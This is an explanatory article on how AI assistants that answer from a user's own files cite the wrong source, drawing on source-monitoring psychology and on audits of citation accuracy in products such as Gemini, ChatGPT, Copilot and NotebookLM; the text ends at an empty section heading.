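# Source misattribution in assistants that answer from a user's own documents

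## How assistants answer from personal documents, and how a source can be wrong

Some AI assistants answer questions from a person's own files, emails and notes. The assistant searches the collection, passes what it finds to a language model, and returns an answer with citations to the documents. Some of those citations are wrong. The assistant may cite the wrong document, or cite a document for something the model learned in training. Both are cases of source misattribution, which means crediting a claim to a source it did not come from. People make the same mistake with their own memories, and psychologists study it as part of research on source monitoring, the mental processes people use to decide where a memory came from.

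Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all offer assistants that answer from a user's own documents. Google's Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until July 2026, answers from documents the user uploads. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) puts its users at more than 30 million. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) describes a separate feature that connects the Gemini app to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Microsoft's Copilot draws on a worker's emails, files, chats and meetings, according to *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. ChatGPT's Company Knowledge feature searches connected apps and is available on business, enterprise and education plans, according to OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*. The launch announcement, *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, lists Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive and GitHub among the apps.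 In the workplace products, a user's "own" documents include any the user has permission to open, many of them written by colleagues.

### From folder to cited answer

In a hypothetical case, a tenant keeps four documents in one folder: an old lease with 30 days' notice, the renewal that replaced it with 60 days' notice, an email in which the landlord suggests 45 days, and a flatmate's separate lease with 90 days. The tenant asks the assistant how much notice to give. The assistant should answer 60 days and cite the renewal's notice clause.

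Before the user asks a question, the assistant splits each document into short passages that the search step can later pass to the model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, cut Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page's title in front of each. A title can help identify the document a passage came from. In a lease, for example, the parties' names and the date are usually on the first page and the notice clause is several pages later, so a passage that contains only the clause may not show whose lease it is or when it applied.

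The search step then ranks the passages by how well they match the question. It can match words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Microsoft describes a Copilot search that works by meaning and also accepts keywords. Wallat and colleagues used a keyword search to find 30 passages, reordered them with a second model, and kept five. In newer products, the model can run several searches of its own before it answers.

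An assistant has to select what to read from a large archive. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens at once, but a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). The tenant's folder is small enough to fit whole, but choosing the right source is still difficult because all four documents concern notice, and three probably do so in almost the same words.

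Next, the assistant assembles a prompt from the question, the selected passages with a label for each, and usually an instruction to rely on them. The model generates its answer from this prompt and from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. The resulting text does not show which words draw on the passages and which draw on training. Blending occurs when parametric knowledge enters an answer that the assistant presents as drawn from the documents.

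*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes generation-time citation, where the model writes the text and its citation markers in one pass, from post-hoc citation, where a second pass adds or checks citations in a finished draft. When an assistant cites is separate from when it searches. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of the methods using external evidence fetch it before generating and 18% afterwards, but an assistant that searches first and answers from the passages can still add its citations last, by searching again for supporting text. Some designs are mixed, such as Command R+, the model that Wallat and colleagues tested, which drafts an answer without citations and then produces a version with them.

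Wallat and colleagues call after-the-fact citations unfaithful by design, since a later search for support cannot reflect how the answer arose. This holds for methods that search for agreeing text, but not for every method that runs afterwards. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes post-hoc methods that trace sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns, which are internal signals from producing the answer. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) also aims at "contributive attribution", meaning the sources that actually contributed to a piece of text. However, its evaluation measured overlap with sentences that annotators had marked as the right ones, which is closer to testing whether a source supports the text.

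### Correctness and faithfulness

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call it faithful only if the search step also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the claim. A correct citation can therefore be unfaithful, because a document can support a claim without having influenced it.

They also distinguish the statement, meaning the few words a citation is attached to, from the claim behind it. The cited statements in their test had a median length of four tokens. In the tenant's answer, the statement might be just "60 days". The claim is that this tenant must give 60 days' notice under the lease now in force, and a document can contain the statement without supporting the claim.

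The makers differ in whether they promise support or faithfulness. Microsoft offers "citations you can check", which concerns support. OpenAI's launch announcement promised faithfulness, telling users that they would see "exactly what sources it used", together with the snippets it drew from. Google makes a weaker promise for Personal Intelligence, that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used. In Gemini Notebook, the citations are direct quotations that users can click to see the original, according to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*. For a very short source, the product cites the whole document and shows no passage, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. A quotation makes it easy to check whether a source supports the answer, but it is no evidence that the source influenced the answer. According to the same Gemini Notebook help page, chat responses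 draw only on the user's sources, but the page also describes newer functions that search the web.

### Five ways to get the lease wrong

In the invented case, the assistant could go wrong in at least these ways:

| Answer | Cited document | Where the claim came from | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | Old lease | Renewal | Right answer, wrong document |
| "30 days" | Renewal | Training | A general norm credited to the renewal |
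| "Your lease requires 45 days" | Landlord's email | Landlord's email | A suggestion stated as a contract term |
| "90 days" | Flatmate's lease | Flatmate's lease | Another person's term applied to the user |
| "60 days" | Renewal | Training | Correct citation to a document the model did not use |

A wrong citation can do damage even when the answer is right. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a tenant "60 days" but cites an old lease that says 30. If the tenant checks that lease, they may well trust the signed document over the assistant. This error can happen when a prompt contains two passages with nearly the same wording, because the model has to attach the correct short label to one of them.

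Crediting a general norm to the renewal is a case of blending. Microsoft warns that Copilot may give "a more general answer" when it finds no relevant source that it can access. If the assistant says plainly that 30 days is a common notice period, the tenant knows to look further. Citing the renewal falsely presents that general information as a term of the contract. The tenant can at least detect the error by checking the renewal, which contains a different number.

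The mistaken citation of the landlord's email is harder to catch, because the email does contain "45 days" and a check that looked only for the number would pass it. But the email doesn't support the claim that the lease requires this. Venkatachary lists a similar fault in Gemini, which often treats a transaction record as proof of a completed action. For example, it may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.

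Gemini's testers also saw it attribute one person's preferences to another. In Venkatachary's example, someone buys heavy metal tickets as a present for a brother, and the model infers from the receipt that the buyer likes heavy metal. An assistant could make the same mistake with the flatmate's lease. The citation would look correct because the clause exists, concerns notice and mentions 90 days, and only the name on another page would show that the lease is the flatmate's.

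The answer in the last row of the table looks identical to a perfect one. Suppose the model guessed 60 days from its training and then found a passage that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The tenant loses nothing this year, but if next year's renewal changes the term to 75 days, a model that never relied on the document may still answer 60.

A wrong "30 days" has the same ambiguity. The number could come from the old lease, whose clause was in the prompt, or from training, and in both cases the assistant may write the same sentence and cite the renewal. Deleting the old lease would fix the error only if the number came from there. Even if the assistant cited the old lease, it could have attached that citation to a number it had learned in training. Because the output alone cannot show where the number came from, finding out takes an experiment, such as changing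 the number in a passage and asking again.

### What sets personal collections apart

Most research on citations uses Wikipedia or the open web. Personal archives differ from these in ways that matter for all five errors.

Drafts, renewals and forwarded copies fill a personal archive with near-identical text. In *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering benchmark from the mailboxes of 150 people at Enron, an energy company whose emails a US regulator had released. They removed 289,303 of the 517,401 emails as near-duplicates, such as a daily bulletin with small changes, and another 35,339 because some other email contained them whole. These removals made up 63% of the corpus. The count pools all the mailboxes, so a message in both the sender's and the recipient's folders could count as a copy, and one person's mail may hold a smaller share. Because of the cleaning,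 EnronQA scores come from an archive with far fewer duplicates than the original mailboxes.

Near-copies make the search step itself less accurate. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked about particular versions of software documentation and UK statutes, and about changes between versions. One question named version 2.0 of a programming library, but the search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the later pages all discussed the relevant setting and the version number had little effect on the ranking. An assistant with ordinary search answered 34–58% of the software questions correctly, depending on the model, and 21–26% of the legal ones. Some questions, such as when a feature first appeared, could not be answered from any single passage, so confusion between versions does not account for every failure. An index that recorded versions and limited the search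 to the right one raised accuracy on the software questions by 21 to 47 percentage points.

This evidence comes from public texts with orderly version labels. Private files often lack such labels, and Microsoft advises users with several similar files to point Copilot at the specific one. OpenAI's launch announcement describes ranking sources by recency and quality. In the lease folder, ranking by recency could favour the landlord's email.

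Duplicates can also push the record the assistant needs out of the top results. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, includes a case in which the top three results were near-copies of the current request, and none of the first twenty identified the user's close roommate.

The same people and events recur across a personal collection. *MyPCBench* (2026), which simulates the computer of a fictional user, spreads one trip to Philadelphia over a lodging booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, two boarding passes, three emails and some chat messages. Several of these could support the same claim about the trip. A citation to the bank charge may be correct even if the model took the information from an email, so a citation can more easily be correct without being faithful than in a collection that records each fact once. Christmann and Weikum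 (2025), in *The ReQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information*, handle the overlap by merging records that cover the same time, such as a workout that appears in both a calendar and a social media post.

Private facts are mostly absent from training data. Without any documents, the language model that Ryan and colleagues tested answered fewer than 5% of the EnronQA questions correctly, against more than 60% on popular public benchmarks. Part of this gap arises because the researchers kept only EnronQA questions that two models had failed to answer without the email. On TriviaQA, one of the public benchmarks, adding a document to the prompt lowered accuracy unless the search found the right one about 85% of the time. A model is unlikely to produce a stranger's flight number from training, so a correct one almost certainly came from the documents. But it could produce a plausible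 notice period for a tenant from training, because the usual terms are common knowledge even though the tenant's own term is private.

Finally, the owner of the archive wrote many of the documents or once read them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, assumes as part of its design, not as a finding, that people know roughly what their files contain and where they are, but not the exact wording. If that is true, a tenant might notice that 90 days is far too long but accept 30 days when the correct figure is 60. In one of the few trials on real personal records, Christmann and Weikum had 20 undergraduates each ask ReQAP 20 questions about their own data, on their own machines. The students rated how certain they were about whether an answer was correct, averaging 8.6 out of 10. Those ratings measure confidence, not accuracy, and a tenant who wrongly remembers signing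 for 30 days could be just as confident.

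## Source-monitoring theory and how psychologists measure source errors

A tenant who firmly remembers reading "30 days" in the current lease may have read it in the old one, heard it from a friend, or assumed it because 30 days is common. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a model of reality monitoring, which is how people separate what they perceived from what they only thought or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a broader framework for memory sources of all kinds. The classic experiments used word lists, pictures and short texts rather than people's own files, so they are better evidence of why source errors happen than of how often they happen in a personal archive.

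### How people infer a source

According to the framework, memories carry no label that gives their source, so people infer it from what a memory contains and from what they expect memories of that kind to be like. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, lists features such as objects, places, people, colours, emotions and thoughts at the time. If the tenant can picture the number just above a signature, the number probably came from a document. If no page, place or occasion comes to mind, the tenant may attribute the number to general knowledge.

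In the reality-monitoring model, people distinguish memories of perceived events from memories of imagined ones by using average differences between them. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to have more information about the mental work that produced them, such as the effort of forming an image. People can therefore treat vividness as a sign that something happened and remembered effort as a sign that they thought it up. Both cues sometimes mislead because the two groups overlap. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. Thoughts that come without effort are especially hard to attribute to the right source. People have more trouble with reality monitoring for their actual dreams than for dreams they deliberately make up, presumably because memories of actual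 dreams contain less information about mental work.

People have many effortless thoughts as they read. Johnson and Mitchell describe a 1973 experiment in which people heard that a man "dropped the delicate glass pitcher" and often remembered hearing that he broke it. The listeners had drawn a reasonable inference and later attributed it to the sentence. A tenant could similarly infer a term while reading a lease and later remember it as part of the text.

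People make most source judgements quickly, based on how a memory seems. Slower judgements also draw on other memories and reasoning. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People are more likely to judge slowly when a mistake would be serious. They make more errors when they have little time, divide their attention or accept weak evidence.

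Correct and mistaken attributions come from the same process, so a mistaken one can feel correct. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, review brain-imaging work that fits this view. In one experiment, true and false memories of where an item had appeared produced similar activity in the parahippocampal cortex, an area involved in memory for context. Another found differences between correct and mistaken source memories, so the overlap is not complete. Mitchell and MacPherson also describe "context borrowing", in which details of one real event become attached to the memory of a related event. This can produce a rich and convincing false memory. For instance, the tenant might remember signing the renewal at the kitchen table where they had actually signed the old lease.

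Source judgements fall into three types, depending on what a person has to tell apart:

- **External source monitoring** separates two outside sources, such as two speakers or two documents.
- **Internal source monitoring** separates a person's own thoughts from their own acts, such as meaning to send an email and sending it.
- **Reality monitoring** separates an outside source from the person's own thoughts, such as a term in a lease and a guess about it.

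In all three, the framework predicts more confusion when the sources are more alike, because the remembered features are then less useful for telling them apart. Sources can be perceptually similar, like two voices, or similar in meaning, like two notice clauses.

Psychologists also distinguish item memory from source memory. The tenant has item memory if they recognise "60 days" as something they have come across, and source memory if they know where. Source tasks are generally harder, and inattention during learning harms source memory more than recognition, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. Source memory also takes longer to emerge. In experiments that force early answers, people can tell old items from new ones before they can tell seen items from imagined ones.

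A strong memory of an item can make a person overconfident about its source. Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance*, note that people often express high confidence in sources they misremember, and that earlier work found this more often when they were highly confident about the item. A user who knows a flight number by heart could therefore be confident but wrong about which email it came from.

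### Asking whether a word was heard or imagined

The standard experiment adds a source question to a recognition test. Participants study items from two or more sources. Later they see or hear those items mixed with new ones and say whether each is old or new and, if old, where it came from. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, used this design to test the prediction about similarity.

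In the experiment, 24 students heard a lab assistant say some words and imagined others. One group imagined saying the words themselves, another imagined them in a second assistant's voice, and a third imagined them in the first assistant's voice. About three minutes later, the students took a surprise test on those 30 words and 30 new ones, labelling each "heard", "imagined" or "new".

For the words each student correctly called old, the researchers calculated the share for which the student also gave the right source. The average was 89% for students who used their own voice, 78% for those who used the second assistant's voice, and 62% for those who used the speaker's voice. Guessing between the two sources would give about 50%. Recognition of old and new words barely differed across the three groups, at 84%, 77% and 80%. Making the sources more alike therefore impaired source memory but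 left item memory roughly intact.

Most of the extra errors went in one direction. Students who imagined words in the speaker's voice later called 44% of those words "heard" and 34% "imagined". They called heard words "imagined" 12% of the time. The groups had only seven to nine members, but the researchers found the same effect in a second experiment with 15 women who heard the speaker only on tape. Source scores were 75% for words imagined in the participant's own voice and 64% for words imagined in the speaker's.

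Johnson, Foley and Leach suggest that after a phone call or an exchange of letters, people may be especially likely to confuse what someone said with what they imagined that person saying, because there is less to see and hear. They did not test letters. The suggestion would also apply to email, where messages from different people appear in the same typeface on the same screen.

### Misleading information after an event

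In eyewitness research, the two sources are usually an event and something a person reads about it afterwards. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) reviews the early experiments. In one by Loftus, Burns and Miller, people saw slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign, and some then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign. When participants later chose between the two slides, the misled group chose the wrong one more often. Loftus proposed that the new information had overwritten the old memory. Critics replied that people might be guessing, or going along with what the experimenter appeared to believe.

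Lindsay and Johnson (1989) tested another explanation, that people remember the misleading detail but lose track of where they came across it. Their participants looked at a picture and then read a description of it. For half of them, the description mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some participants then took a yes/no test on whether each object had been in the picture, while the others said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

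Misled participants who took the yes/no test often said that objects from the text had been in the picture, but those who answered the source question showed no such effect. A person taking a yes/no test may accept an object merely because it is familiar, whereas the source question makes them consider why it is familiar.

The result had two possible weaknesses. Participants in the yes/no group might have thought that "present in the picture" included objects they had only read about, and the other group might have guessed from the source question that the text contained extra objects. Lindsay and Johnson changed the instructions to deal with both problems and got the same result.

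The original experiment tested people straight after they read the text, when source memory should be at its best. Nuest repeated it with a delay of one week, and the source question still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people, a group that generally has more trouble with source memory.

These findings suggest that asking "where did you read that?" can prevent some errors, but not that it would prevent most errors in a personal archive. Memories of two leases are harder to tell apart than memories of a picture and a text. Everyone in the imagined-voice experiment answered a source question, yet students who had imagined words in the speaker's voice still gave the wrong source for more than half of the imagined words they recognised.

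### Unconscious plagiarism

People can also remember an idea and wrongly believe it was their own, an error called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. Cases outside the laboratory are hard to prove because two people can have the same idea independently, and an accused plagiarist may be lying. Experimenters in the laboratory have a record of who said what.

Brown and Murphy (1989) asked groups of people to take turns naming members of a category. Each person later tried to recall their own contributions and to think of new ones. Participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

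That range applies only to one task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found themselves and to find more. They plagiarised substantially more often than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The rate also depended on the delay before the test and on how thoroughly participants had processed the words. People can evidently take credit for a computer's contributions, although a word puzzle from 1993 differs greatly from a written answer with citations.

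People also credit their own ideas to others, which vanity does not easily explain. When asked to recall a partner's answers, they often include some of their own, and these make up a larger share of what they recall than the partner's answers do when they try to recall their own. Confusion about sources would produce errors in both directions. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, likewise finds source monitoring the most plausible explanation.

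### Remembering which document said what

Research on reading is closer to the lease folder example, because the sources are documents and the reader has to connect each claim with one of them. Perfetti, Rouet and Britt (1999) proposed that a skilled reader of several texts builds in memory both an account of the situation the texts describe and a record of the documents themselves. This record includes who wrote the documents and how they relate to each other, with links from documents to claims. A reader can have a good account of the situation but few of these links. The tenant would then know all the notice periods in the folder but not which document gave each one.

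Readers seem to form more of these links when documents disagree. Braasch, Rouet, Vibert and Britt (2012) gave people short news stories in which two sources made claims that either agreed or conflicted. When the claims conflicted, readers paid more attention to the sources and remembered them better. This is likely because readers can't merge conflicting claims into one account, so the simplest way to make sense of them is to attribute each claim to its source.

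Personal archives may rarely provide this help. Drafts and forwarded copies mostly match, so readers have little reason to notice which one they are reading. The leases give different notice periods, but the tenant may have read them a year apart and never compared them. In the news stories, by contrast, the conflicting claims were only a few lines apart.

### Separating memory from guessing

The share of correct source answers is a poor measure of source memory. A person who credits every familiar item to source A gets all the familiar items from A right without remembering the source. Weaker preferences also distort the score. In the imagined-voice experiment, students who had imagined words in their own voice called 15% of the new words "heard" and 2% "imagined". Nobody had said or imagined the new words, so the difference shows that these students favored "heard" when they had no memory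 of a source to rely on.

Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder (1996) used a multinomial processing tree to deal with this problem. The model splits each answer into a series of steps, gives each step a probability, and estimates those probabilities from how often people give each answer. A simple version for two sources, A and B, has five:

- **D** is the probability that the person recognises an old item as old, or a new item as new.
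- **d** is the probability that the person remembers the source of an old item they have recognised.
- **a** is the probability of guessing "A" for a recognised item whose source they do not remember.
- **b** is the probability of guessing "old" for an item they have not recognised as old or new.
- **g** is the probability of guessing "A" after guessing "old".

A person can correctly answer "A" for an item from A in three ways. They may recognise the item and remember its source, with probability Dd. They may recognise it, forget the source and guess A, with probability D(1−d)a. Or they may fail to recognise it, guess that it is old and guess A, with probability (1−D)bg. Only one of these routes can occur on a given trial, so the probabilities add up:

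P("A") = Dd + D(1−d)a + (1−D)bg

The other formulas follow in the same way. A person can answer "B" for an item from A only by guessing B on one of the two guessing routes, so a becomes 1−a and g becomes 1−g. The Dd term disappears because a remembered source is never wrong in this model. To answer "new", the person must fail to recognise the item and guess that it is new. For an item from B, the Dd term appears in the formula for answering "B". A new item has no source to remember, and recognising it as new leads directly to the correct answer.

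The last column of the table uses D = 0.8, d = 0.5, a = g = 0.7 and b = 0.5. These values describe someone who recognises most items, remembers the source of half of those, and leans towards A when guessing.

| Item | Answer | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | "A" | Dd + D(1−d)a + (1−D)bg | 0.75 |
| From A | "B" | D(1−d)(1−a) + (1−D)b(1−g) | 0.15 |
| From A | "new" | (1−D)(1−b) | 0.10 |
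| From B | "A" | D(1−d)a + (1−D)bg | 0.35 |
| From B | "B" | Dd + D(1−d)(1−a) + (1−D)b(1−g) | 0.55 |
| From B | "new" | (1−D)(1−b) | 0.10 |
| New | "A" | (1−D)bg | 0.07 |
| New | "B" | (1−D)b(1−g) | 0.03 |
| New | "new" | D + (1−D)(1−b) | 0.90 |

This person attributes 75% of items from A and 55% of items from B to the correct source. The gap comes from a bias towards guessing A, not from better memory for A, since D and d are the same for both sources. For items from A, memory contributes 40 percentage points, guessing the source of a recognised item contributes 28, and guessing both that an item was seen and where it came from contributes 7. For items from B, memory again contributes 40 points, but the two kinds of guess contribute 12 and 3. With no source memory (d = 0), the same person would still get 63% of the items from A and 27% of those from B right.

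Averaging over A and B gives 65%, which removes the effect of the preference if the test has equally many items from each. But the average still mixes source memory with item memory. If D falls to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the average drops to 45%, even though the person remembers the source of recognised items just as often. Johnson, Foley and Leach reduced this problem by scoring only the words that people had called old. Some of those words are lucky guesses, so in the example this score would still fall from about 72% to 64%.

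Researchers can recover the model's hidden values because each affects the answers differently. The test must include new items because the estimates of D, b and g depend on them. The example person answers "new" to 90% of new items and 10% of old ones, and the difference gives D = 0.8. They wrongly call 10% of new items old, and dividing that by 1−D gives b = 0.5. They attribute 70% of these false alarms to A, so g = 0.7. They answer "A" for 75% of items from A and 35% of items from B. The difference of 0.40 equals D × d, so d = 0.5. The remaining formulas then give a = 0.7. With real data, researchers fit all the values together because the frequencies contain sampling error.

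Applying the same arithmetic to the published averages from the imagined-voice experiment gives a d of about 0.9 for students who used their own voice, 0.7 for those who used the second assistant's voice and 0.3 for those who used the speaker's voice. These figures are approximate because the groups were small and students recognised imagined words somewhat better than heard ones. Even so, a change in guessing is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

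Researchers using the model have to set some of its values equal, and a wrong choice can distort the rest. If D and d could differ between A and B, and D could differ again for new items, there would be eight unknown values. The test yields only six independent frequencies, because the percentages for the three answers to each type of item must add up to 100%. The model also treats source memory as all or nothing, whereas Johnson and her colleagues describe memories with more or less detail. Finally, d measures only what people can retrieve during the test. The standard test presents items without any cue to their source, so Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, designed a version meant to make stored source information easier to retrieve. A tenant who can't remember which document "60 days" came from when shown the phrase alone might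 remember on seeing the renewal's first page.

### How far the framework fits assistants

The framework applies directly to people who use assistants. After reading an assistant's answer, they may later have to decide whether a fact came from a document, the assistant or their own assumptions. Experiments have begun to test how well AI users can do this.

Source-monitoring theory applies to assistants by analogy. When an assistant takes a term from the renewal but cites the old lease, it confuses two outside sources, as a person does when external source monitoring fails. If the analogy holds, such errors should be more common among documents with similar wording, dates or authors. When an assistant attributes a norm it learned in training to the renewal, the error resembles a failure of reality monitoring, with parametric knowledge in place of the person's own thoughts. The match is loose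 because training data also came from outside the model. Parametric knowledge is more like the general knowledge that a person picked up long ago from a source they have forgotten.

The distinction between memory and guessing is also useful for assistants. If an assistant always cites the first passage in its prompt, and the search step puts the right passage first 70% of the time, the assistant will cite the right document 70% of the time without distinguishing between documents. A tester could detect this by shuffling the passages, much as psychologists use new items to detect a preference for one source.

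The analogy is weakest where it concerns memory. In human experiments, participants no longer have the original material when they are asked about its source. An assistant answers with the labeled passages still in its prompt, more like a student in an open-book exam, so fading memories and long delays cannot explain why it cites the wrong lease. The framework's premise that memories carry no source labels also doesn't hold for these passages, although a label may not show whose lease a clause belongs to. Parametric knowledge is more like human memory in this respect, because the model produces it without a source text in the prompt and usually without a record of where it came from.

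A person who says "I read it in the lease" has usually judged a memory, however hastily. A language model generates a citation marker in the same way as the words around it, so the marker alone is no evidence that a comparable judgement took place. Researchers can test whether a model's internal signals differ between claims from passages and claims from training, but the human experiments cannot settle that question.

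Finally, psychologists know the correct source of each item because they presented it themselves. Someone checking an assistant's citation usually has no record of where the answer came from, so a post-rationalised citation can pass a check for support even though it would be an error in a source-monitoring test. To score assistants as psychologists score people, researchers have to control where the information comes from, for example by altering the passages.

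## Audits of whether cited documents support the answers

A checker who has no record of where an answer came from can still open the cited document and see whether it supports the claim. Auditors do this for as few as several dozen answers or as many as several thousand. Most have studied news and web search, where anyone can read the cited pages. There is much less evidence about documents a user supplies or a user's own messages.

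### How auditors score support

An auditor collects answers with their citations, splits each answer into claims, and compares each claim with the documents cited for it. The auditor can then calculate citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, describes an early audit in which Liu and colleagues measured citation recall for four search assistants.

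Suppose the assistant gives the tenant four claims with five citations:

- Notice is 60 days (cites the renewal).
- Notice must be in writing (cites the renewal and the flatmate's lease).
- Rent is due until the last day (cites the renewal and the landlord's email, which doesn't mention rent).
- The deposit comes back within 14 days (no citation).

If the renewal supports the first three claims, recall is three out of four, or 75%. Precision is three out of five, or 60%, because the flatmate's lease and the email don't support any claim about this tenancy's terms. An assistant can score high on precision by citing very little. If it kept only the citation for "60 days", its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%.

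The auditor also has to choose whether to count claims, sentences or answers. For example, ten answers of five sentences each, with two claims per sentence, contain 100 claims. The table shows the share of claims, sentences and answers that would contain a fault if 10 of those claims lacked support.

| Where the ten unsupported claims are | Claims | Sentences | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each answer | 10% | 20% | 100% |
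| Two in one sentence, in five answers | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| All in one answer | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The assistant's error rate per claim is the same in every row, but the reported failure rate could be 10% or 100%. Longer answers also raise the rate per answer, since each extra claim can fail. Auditors also differ in how strict they are, for example in whether they count a claim with no citation as a failure.

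### Three assistants on 300 supplied documents

The closest thing to an audit of a personal collection comes from journalism research. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wanted the collection to resemble one a reporter might build for a story.

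They asked each tool five questions, ranging from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a specific request for point-by-point information from particular court cases. They repeated the questions with random samples of 10 and 100 documents and with all 300, and made sure every sample contained the two documents named in the most specific question.

ChatGPT, running GPT-5, searched the uploaded files and accepted at most 100, so it produced 10 responses where the others produced 15. NotebookLM also searched the files, and it attached citations to its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole collection, about 923,000 tokens, in its prompt instead of searching it. The tests ran in July and August 2025, and all three products now use newer models.

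One of the authors read the 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that the documents did not support. The coding scheme came from earlier work by Rawte and colleagues and has three dimensions:

- **Orientation** is whether the model distorted a factually correct prompt or elaborated on an incorrect one.
- **Category** is the type of error, such as a wrong number or a wrong date.
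- **Degree** is how serious the error is. A mild error adds a questionable detail to correct information, a moderate one is false but plausible, and an alarming one is a fundamental distortion or a complete fabrication.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Faulty responses contained an average of four errors each from Gemini, three from NotebookLM and 1.5 from ChatGPT, which implies about 36 errors in all. Half of them were moderate and five were alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a possible TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited.

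The paper contains two mistakes in its numbers. Its results section lists 15 responses for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini, the reverse of its methods section. The methods section is almost certainly right, because ChatGPT could not take 300 documents and the error counts add up only that way. The rate for each tool is 40% either way. Hagar and colleagues also write that 64% of the faulty responses contained a moderate or alarming error. That figure describes errors rather than responses, because 23 of the 36 errors is 64%, while no whole number of the 12 faulty responses is.

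NotebookLM's lead is suggestive at best. If the 12 faulty responses had fallen at random among the 40, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer about 7% of the time. The responses also answer the same five questions, so they are not independent. The lead was clearest on the specific question, where ChatGPT and Gemini made errors at every collection size. Hagar and colleagues attribute the lead to NotebookLM's combination of search and explicit citations, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of document handling from the effect of the underlying model.

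The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. Almost none of the errors fitted the existing categories, so the author filed them under "miscellaneous" and then looked for patterns. The tools rarely invented names or numbers, although several responses contained made-up quotations. More often they added confident descriptions of the documents that nothing in the text supported, such as that an article was "written for a general audience".

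The other common error, which all three tools made, was to present an attributed opinion as fact. A senator's view from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and worries that a news article had quoted from a source became the assistant's own assertions. Even when a tool hedged with a phrase like "is seen as", it didn't say who held the view.

An assistant that states the landlord's suggested 45 days as a term of the lease makes the same mistake. To catch it, a checker has to ask who made the claim and whether the document endorses it.

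That lesson probably applies to personal archives too, perhaps more strongly, because notes and emails often don't identify speakers as carefully as court filings and news reports do. A note that reads "boiler needs replacing" could be the opinion of the owner, a plumber or a salesman. The rates apply less well to personal archives. Journalists had covered the TikTok case heavily, so the models could have learned a lot about it in training, but they could not have learned about a private tenancy that way. The collection also came from a search for relevant material on one subject, and it lacked the drafts and forwarded copies that fill a mailbox.

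### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit that used the open web, working with the BBC and 21 other media organisations in 18 countries. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), each organisation put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks).

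At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses. This category includes claims that the cited source does not support, but also responses with no sources and sourcing claims that nobody could verify. Gemini supplied a quarter of the responses but more than half of those with significant sourcing problems. These problems appeared in 72% of its responses, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

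Gemini made a wrong-document error outside the laboratory when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It credited its account to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. Gemini also presented the programme's satirical jokes as news.

The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This may have encouraged assistants to credit the broadcaster even when they had not found its material, so the rates might be lower without it. People do give personal assistants similar instructions, such as "answer from my lease". The journalists were also judging how products treated their own employers' work, so they had both expertise and a stake in the result.

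### Google's AI Overviews

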